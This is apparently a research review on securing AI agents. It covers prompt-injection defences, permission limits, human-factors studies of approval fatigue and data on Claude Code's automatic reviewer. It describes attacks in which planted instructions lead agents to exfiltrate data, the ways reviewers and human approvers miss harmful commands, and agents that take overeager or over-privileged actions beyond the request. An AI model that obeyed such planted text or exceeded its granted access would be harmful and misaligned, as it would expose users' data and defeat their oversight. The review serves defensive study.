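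Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when agents work together. They asked three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original plans, but the coordinator copied the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as the user's words, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Although each agent was secure by itself, together they formed a confused deputy. The researchers had left CaMeL's data rules switched off, and a rule about outside recipients might have stopped the email. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels.

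A simpler defence in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) lists the tools that the request requires and flags calls to any other tool.

| Defence | Test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Completion about the same |
| Progent | ASB, a second benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% | Completion about the same |
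| CaMeL on each agent | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | Modest loss in earlier single-agent tests |
| multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | Some loss, smaller for stronger models |
| Tool list from the request | Replayed AgentDojo runs | 45.7% | About 93% lower | At least 15% of tasks need a missing tool |

Separate teams have achieved these large reductions with quite different designs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent, which used hand-written policies, with a newer system for agents that delegate work. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents with Progent completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of office tasks, and those with the newer system completed 58.8 and 86.7 per cent.

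Progent's headline result doesn't test its main guarantee. In the main tests, Shi, He and colleagues automatically approved every widening of the policy, to represent a careless user. The check for wider policies therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction to 1.0 per cent must have come from the model that wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the policies instead, attack success fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of policy updates widened the agent's access, so the reviewer had few to consider. On the second benchmark, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions were so similar to legitimate ones that the researchers thought people would struggle to tell them apart too.

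The absolute benefit also shrinks as models get better at ignoring planted text. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5 per cent. The relative reduction is about the same as a cut from 39.9 to a few per cent, but it prevents about 6 successful attacks in every 100 attempts instead of nearly 40. *Least-Privilege Auditing* includes a small trial with a newer agent, which followed the planted instruction in none of 20 undefended runs, so the defence had nothing to prevent. Twenty runs are too few to show that an agent is safe, since one that follows planted instructions a tenth of the time would still have a 12 per cent chance of following none in 20 runs. But the trial suggests that results from older agents overstate what the same limits would prevent today, at least against the same attacks.

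### Harm within the permitted set

A limit can't prevent harm from an action that the task requires. In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of permission to read email, which allows an agent to collect password-reset links as well as summarise meeting notes. A series of permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result, as in the supplier-invoice example.

They support this with a mathematical argument that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The argument is based on the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict for every program whether it will finish. A sandbox doesn't need to make such predictions, because it only has to check each action when the agent attempts it. So the argument doesn't weaken the case for enforcing limits that someone can write down. The email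 example is the stronger objection, because the harmful use and the legitimate one involve the same action.

In Lia and Dipta's Backdrop benchmark, a list of allowed tools based on the task should block the "boundary" requests, because they involve an app that the task doesn't need. It would do little against the "authority" requests, which hurt the stronger models most. For example, it wouldn't block the email about a different password, because the agent needs the password tool for its task. Only a rule about the exact value would help, and someone would need to know the right value when writing the rule.

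A narrow sandbox still limits the harm from such failures. If the agent can reach only a test account, the attacker gets only that account's password.

### How users set and change limits

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set limits for agents, and compares them with five commercial agents. It examines how users state the limits, how the software turns them into rules, and how the rules are enforced. Users may write in plain language, choose from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never", or write detailed rules. Some systems instead predict the limits from the user's request. Ordinary code or a second model can enforce the rules, or the user can decide each time.

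Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to keep the user's effort low, eleven express limits in an unambiguous formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None does all three. One likely reason is that plain language is the easiest way to state a limit, but turning it into exact rules usually takes a model, which can misinterpret it. Michael and Roesner still think a system could do all three, since several already combine two. They also found that only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and that nobody had formally verified the enforcement code.

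The commercial agents that the researchers tested in May and June 2026 mostly either asked the user for approval constantly or relied on a model that the user could barely control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser for which they couldn't set limits. It opened Gmail there without asking, although the same step needed permission when ChatGPT ran locally. A user who had restricted only the local connection would still have left the mailbox accessible through the remote browser. Companies update these products often, so some details may have changed.

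Security specialists think permission frameworks for agents still need work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas for improvement. These frameworks came third in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems and better sharing of information about incidents. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

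### What tight limits cost

Agents are useful largely because nobody has to plan their steps in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and passwords at the start. To narrow the access properly, someone has to decide which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs one, which file or recipient it may use, how much data comes back, and what any helper agent receives, then revise those decisions when the work changes.

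Limits that are too tight stop legitimate work. At least 15 per cent of the ordinary tasks in *Least-Privilege Auditing* needed a tool that the list left out. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains planted instructions (an invented figure) and the agent follows them 45.7 per cent of the time. Per 1,000 tasks, the list would prevent about 0.43 successful attacks and leave at least 150 tasks without a tool they need, or about 350 for each attack prevented. If one task in ten contained an attack, the ratio would be about 3.5 to one. A missing tool may cause only a short delay while someone grants it, whereas a successful attack may do great harm, so even the first ratio could be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments.

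Better methods can limit permissions with less effect on how many tasks agents complete. *PRISM* (2026) tests a way to remove tools that an agent's role doesn't need. It found no statistically significant fall in completed tasks compared with full access, and the method left less potential damage within the agent's reach than Progent did. Its results were weakest where limits are most needed, on the benchmark with the most tools and the largest share of dangerous ones. Agents completed 71.3 per cent of tasks on that benchmark.

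Unneeded access also creates risk when no attacker is involved. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes earlier tests, called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, and did so more often after a temporary failure. An agent given administrator rights "just in case" may therefore use them when an ordinary command times out.

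Ordinary users have more trouble with these choices than administrators do. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data a future assistant could share, and found that they often allowed too much or too little. A model trained on their answers predicted people's choices correctly 85.1 per cent of the time. Using it would spare users many questions, but some of its errors would release data that the user wanted to keep private.

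Limits on permissions are easiest to maintain when an agent's job is narrow and rarely changes. The administrator of the disk-clearing agent could allow it to delete files only in the temporary folder and the folder of old logs. If a software update later moved the old logs, the agent could no longer delete them, the disk would fill up, and somebody would notice. A rule that instead allowed everything except deleting pg_xlog would have failed more dangerously. PostgreSQL's developers renamed that folder pg_wal in version 10, so after the upgrade the rule would have protected a folder that no longer existed, and the agent could have deleted the new one.

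## Why can more approval requests mean less checking?

A person who approves an agent's actions can catch harm that no list of permissions rules out, such as an email sent to the wrong address with a permitted tool. But this works only if the person examines each request. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. Researchers studied similar lapses in pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners long before AI agents existed. They found several causes, and a remedy for one cause often does little for another.

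### Levels and stages of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied underwater machines that a person controls remotely. The operator can steer every movement of a mechanical arm, or watch while a computer does part of the job. They described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting on its own and ignoring the person. A permission prompt is level 5, where the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

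The scale became very influential, but it combines several kinds of work in a single rating. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A system can be highly automated in one of these and barely automated in another. They argued that the choice of what to automate, and how much, matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

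Suppose two administrators each have a disk-clearing agent that must ask before it deletes anything. One lists the folders, reads their sizes, and then asks the agent what to delete. The other asks the agent to free up some space and is asked only whether to delete 40 GB of old logs. Both companies have the same approval rule for deletions and could truthfully report a "human in the loop". But only the first administrator has seen that the largest folder is called pg_xlog. The second also left the agent to gather and analyze the information, and has to judge the decision from the agent's own description.

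### Vigilance

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular jumps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened about 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that. Later experiments found a similar decline in people who monitored semi-automated trains or industrial processes, or watched computer networks for intrusions.

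This applies most directly to someone who watches an agent's activity log, ready to stop the agent. Like a double jump, a line in a fast-moving log is visible only briefly. A permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so an approver can't miss it by looking away.

An approver may still read the hundredth prompt less carefully than the first, though the evidence from comparable work is weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports signs of declining performance in radiologists, who, like approvers, can take as long as they want on each item. The researchers could not rule out that the radiologists had adapted to the test images, so the decline may not carry over to a clinic.

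### Complacency towards reliable machines

People also check less when a machine is usually right. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Each person steered with a joystick and kept the fuel tanks at the right level while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer missed some of them, and the person had to spot those and press a key within ten seconds.

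For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between the two. The researchers told all the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

People with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the steady computer continued to catch few. The gap was significant in every block except the first. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with the steady computer improved but never caught up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people, in which the difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

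It made no significant difference whether the steady computer missed two or seven faults in each block. Supervisors seem to have relaxed because the machine was predictable, even when it consistently performed badly. But the 1992 experiment had so few people in each condition that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. In later experiments, where the automation failed only once in three sessions, realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse as they gained experience with the system.

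Complacency also depends on what else the person has to do. When the participants in the 1993 paper had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

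Most people start an agent so that they can do something else while it runs, and doing something else is the condition that produced complacency in these experiments. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that handing the task back to the person from time to time has reduced complacency in experiments. An administrator might clear the disk by hand once a month, for example, though this gives up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

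### Missing what is rare

Even an approver with no other work and as much time as they need for each request will tend to miss harm if it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who correctly answer "nothing there" many times in a row begin to give up each search sooner.

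Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people searching for a target often see it just after pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
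|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without corrections, the result closely matched the 2005 one, but with them the rise in misses was no longer statistically significant, which means that many of the misses were slips of the hand. However, *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found only a marginal benefit from corrections when the search was difficult. A harmful command may look much like a harmless one, so it may be harder to recognise, once seen, than a tool among toys.

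The effect also seems to occur in skilled professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

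The two readings differed in more than rarity, because the second took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, be more careful with patients they believe to be real. That seems right, although a busy clinic has interruptions that a laboratory doesn't.

Other medical studies did not find the effect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice and were told a different number were abnormal each time. Their accuracy did not change significantly. But half the images were abnormal both times, so the study changed only how many abnormal images the radiologists expected, not how many they saw. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices,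 perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. An approver can do badly by being unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by demanding very strong evidence before refusing. The rarity of harmful requests seems to affect mainly how much evidence approvers demand, which psychologists call the *criterion*. A study that measures only how well approvers tell the two kinds of request apart can therefore find no effect, even when they approve more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones.

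A stricter criterion is often reasonable. Suppose a share *h* of requests is harmful, wrongly refusing a harmless one costs *c*, and wrongly approving a harmful one costs *m*. The approver keeps the expected cost lowest by refusing only if

**L > ((1 − h) / h) × (c / m)**

where *L* is how many times likelier the details of the request would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. Take a missed harm that costs 1,000 times as much as a needless refusal. If half of all requests are harmful, the approver should refuse whenever *L* is above 0.001, which means on the slightest suspicion. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold is about 1. The same person with the same values should then want evidence a thousand times as strong.

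Because harmful actions are rare, refusals also look like mistakes. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a very good approver catches nine of them and wrongly refuses only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 100 of the 109 refusals are then wrong, so in the approver's experience, refusing mostly holds up work for no reason.

Inattention may explain more of the misses than any such calculation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about something else. The target appeared in 10 per cent of searches for one group and 50 per cent for the other. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups, which surprised the researchers.

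Feedback may also affect how often people miss rare targets. Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that people who learned after each search whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. People who got no feedback did not reliably miss more, but raised more false alarms. Approvers of agents are closer to the second group, because they seldom find out at once that they let something harmful through. They may still miss more when harmful requests are rare, since participants in the studies by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues missed more rare targets even without feedback. Cox's results may differ because even the "rare" targets in that study appeared in 20 per cent of searches.

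Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: showing people which parts of the picture they haven't looked at, filming them, and making them wait before they answer. Having two people search has given mixed results. Adding extra searches with known targets did help. In the paper's own experiment, 102 students searched 250 pictures for a T that appeared in a tenth of them. Mixing in 50 more pictures, with feedback after each, made the students better at finding the Ts in the original 250 without noticeably increasing false alarms.

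Planted targets helped mainly when they looked like the real ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared among the planted targets. The method is also not clearly better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

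People's chance of spotting a target seems to depend on how rare that particular kind of target is, at least in a game where players look for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. This suggests that an approver who often refuses requests with small errors could still overlook a rare request that would destroy a database.

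### Warnings that people stop reading

Permission prompts, like software warnings, often use the same words each time. Early versions of Android listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it, and users had to accept the whole list or give up the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each study, 17 per cent paid attention to the list. Only 3 per cent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

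This shows that few people read the lists, but it doesn't show that repetition was the cause, since many may never have read one. To establish *habituation*, a response that weakens as a stimulus repeats, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Vance and colleagues did this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). People heeded permission warnings less and less over three weeks of installing apps on their phones. The decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a separate laboratory experiment, attention to warnings partly recovered overnight.

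Records from real browsers are more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Most of these warnings therefore stopped users from continuing, although experts had been saying for years that nobody read them.

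Browsers show another kind of warning when they can't confirm that a site is genuine. Users continued past a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome. The browsers had different users, so design can't explain the whole gap. But Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits, so Chrome's users saw more repeats of a question they had already answered. Claude Code's option to stop asking about a command also avoids such repeats, but it permanently removes a check.

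Hospitals have the same trouble with software that warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. But in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. A user who approves 95 per cent of an agent's requests may likewise be right nearly every time, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

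Ancker and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, came closest to measuring the effect of each extra request, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the chance that the clinician accepted a given reminder fell by 30 per cent. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance, but clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over the months. Patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways, so the reminders may not account for the whole 30 per cent. Still, the results suggest that the number and repetition of reminders reduce acceptance more than the passage of time does.

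### What people lose when a machine decides

If people check so unreliably, a company might prefer to take them out of most decisions. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine how people perform as more of the work is automated. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce people's workload. But people also coped worse when the automation failed, and they knew less about the state of the system. These losses seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

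Agents choose an action before they ask anyone to approve it. Someone who has let an agent run a server for months may never approve anything harmful and still have no idea how to restore the database if it disappears. Approving each step wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a person can click "yes" without learning anything about the server.

The trade-off doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people understood the situation better when the computer chose among the options, though overall performance improved only slightly. Performance suffered most clearly when a person and the computer drew up the options together. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks.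 Their objection also applies to much of the evidence on complacency and rarity, which comes largely from students and volunteers using simple displays.

### What this predicts for people who approve agents' actions

The catch rate, *d*, should depend on how rare harmful actions are among the requests. In the earlier disk-clearing example, 0.1 per cent of requests are harmful if a person has to approve every action. If the harness asks for approval only 200 times and those requests include eight of the ten harmful actions, the share rises to 4 per cent. That should raise the catch rate, but perhaps by less than a company would hope, because people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment still missed 19 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 10 per cent of searches.

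How carefully a person checks a request probably also depends on how many came before it and how similar they were. Twenty prompts in ten minutes are likely to produce worse decisions than twenty over a day, and the last of twenty similar prompts will probably get less attention than one that looks different. A night's rest probably restores some, but not all, of that attention. To make deletions stand out, a harness could give them a different layout from file edits, as long as it doesn't also give every other action its own layout.

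The catch rate should also depend on what a request shows, as it did in the supplier-invoice experiment. Variety, breaks and planted tests can't help an administrator who doesn't know what pg_xlog is. The request would have to include some of the information the agent gathered, for example that the database is still writing to the folder.

People are also likely to refuse less when refusing causes them more trouble. If a "no" stops the agent for the afternoon, *c* is high and the approver has a reason to let doubtful actions through. *c* is lower if the agent can carry on with other work or propose a safer route. Raising the stakes of a miss might also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. To guard against accidental clicks, it might be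 enough to delay an approved deletion for a few seconds and show a cancel button.

A company could measure how often its approvers catch harmful requests by planting some that the harness never carries out. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar test for breast screening. The planted requests would also make harm seem less rare, which might raise the catch rate. They would need to resemble the actions the company fears most, because an approver who learns to spot fake attempts to delete a database may be no better at noticing an email to the wrong address.

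## How many harmful actions do human and automatic approvers catch?

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic used planted requests to compare human approvers with the automatic reviewer in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

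### The swapped command

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The reviewer's rate stayed flat however long the session had run, while the testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall is a difference between testers who met it early and testers who met it late. Some of the fall could be because testers who get through 50 prompts in a session differ from those who don't, although the research on attention and rare targets also predicts a fall.

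In this study, the testers caught few of the harmful commands that the reviewer missed. They refused only 6 of them, and the other 110 got past both. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

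The testers were paid to work on a practice project and had less to lose than most users, so they might have read less carefully than an administrator whose own database is at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than they otherwise would. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer refused in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The reviewer probably didn't do that, since it blocked very few routine actions in Anthropic's other tests.

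Claude Code users reject about 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before it starts work. The rates aren't directly comparable, because most prompts are for harmless commands and many people probably reject plans over matters of taste. Still, the same users are clearly willing to say no. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, and can judge whether it matches what they want, but they may not know enough to judge a shell command.

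### Flagged sessions from real users

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

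This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which would raise its rate of severe harm even if people reviewed as well as the software. Some harmful actions in that group may never have triggered a prompt, because many users have saved broad rules that allow commands automatically.

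The sample also leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag. If the system flags auto-mode sessions more readily, for example, the auto-mode group would contain a larger share of harmless sessions and look safer. A model did the grading, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The result agrees with the experiment but doesn't prove that switching modes cuts severe harm by more than half.

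### What people catch when the prompt tells them more

Hossain and colleagues' experiment with 80 volunteers suggests that better prompts could raise performance well above the testers' level. Some of the study's harmful requests, such as the email that would send an auditor raw invoice rows instead of totals, combined permitted steps into a forbidden result.

Hossain and colleagues used software that records where each file came from, so that approvers could see how the agent's steps connect. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software links it to everything the agent read to produce it. When the agent later asks to send the file, the prompt can show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt also shows the user's original instruction and leaves the approver to judge whether sending the file would break the rules.

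Each of four groups of 20 people used a different prompt and made 240 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
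| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. After adjustment for differences between scenarios, stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Where the harm depended on a chain of several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. The better prompts also took twice as long to answer, which matters much more for a thousand requests than for ten.

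Software can also use the same record of where files came from to block actions without asking a person. In attacked runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this cut the number with an unauthorised effect from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. The software depends on a complete record, though. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of it, the share of multi-step violations that the software detected fell from 86 to 64 per cent.

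In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background also caught more than Anthropic's testers did. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the 7. Harmful requests were far more common in this study and in Hossain and colleagues' than in Anthropic's, where each tester saw only one per session. People miss fewer targets when targets are common. The actions were also easier for a layperson to understand than shell commands.

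Some approvals that the study counts as misses may not have been mistakes. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, yet 88 per cent of this group allowed it. Only 21 per cent allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants were perhaps accepting a small favour they hadn't thought to ask for. A user who knowingly agrees to an unrequested action authorises it, so a low catch rate for unrequested actions is less worrying than a low catch rate for dangerous ones.

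### Watching an agent and checking its finished work

People can also oversee an agent by watching it work, rather than by answering prompts. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or terms buried in small print. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw a recording of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

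People avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on 4 and less often on 2. For pre-ticked boxes, the rates were 80 per cent when overseeing and 33 per cent when alone. Only about ten people saw each design in each condition, so one person can change a rate by ten points. The rates for overseers also include manipulations that Operator avoided by itself, and it was the most resistant of the six agents that Tang and colleagues tested.

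The participants often succeeded without noticing the trick. They tended to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and otherwise accepted its choices. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulations elsewhere on the page. This kind of oversight can catch an agent that behaves strangely, but the overseer would have no reason to stop a harmful action that looked normal.

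A person can also check the result after the agent has finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39 per cent. Those who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

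Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases with a rating, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have identified most of the failures. Beginner programmers resolved 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. Seeing an obvious failure may make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and a defect in unreleased code is less serious than a deleted database.

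An agent under an attacker's control can also mislead the person who oversees it. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found that an attacker could deceive many of them through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners weighed the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue. The warning also applies to any reviewer that learns from users' past answers. For example, a model trained to agree with Anthropic's testers would learn to approve most of the dangerous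 commands.

### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions in auto mode go ahead without a check by the reviewing model. These include the use of read-only tools and actions covered by a user's narrow allow-rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because version control usually lets the user undo them. The model reviews the rest, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

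The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, because an attacker's hidden instructions would be in them. In the disk-space example, the reviewer would receive the administrator's request, the command that measured the folders and the command to delete pg_xlog, but not the list of folder sizes or a remark by the agent that pg_xlog held old logs. A separate program scans tool outputs for hidden instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to what the agent reads.

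The review has two stages. In the first, the model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first blocks the action. The model then reasons through the same material and either confirms the block or lifts it. The second stage can correct false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

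| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent still means that the reviewer wrongly refuses about 40 in 10,000 actions. If ten of the 10,000 were harmful, about five in six refusals would be wrong, but after a wrong refusal the agent usually only has to try again.

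Anthropic's best estimate is that the reviewer misses 17 per cent of real overeager actions, but this is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from Anthropic's own incidents and sessions, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and the reviewer may do worse on those.

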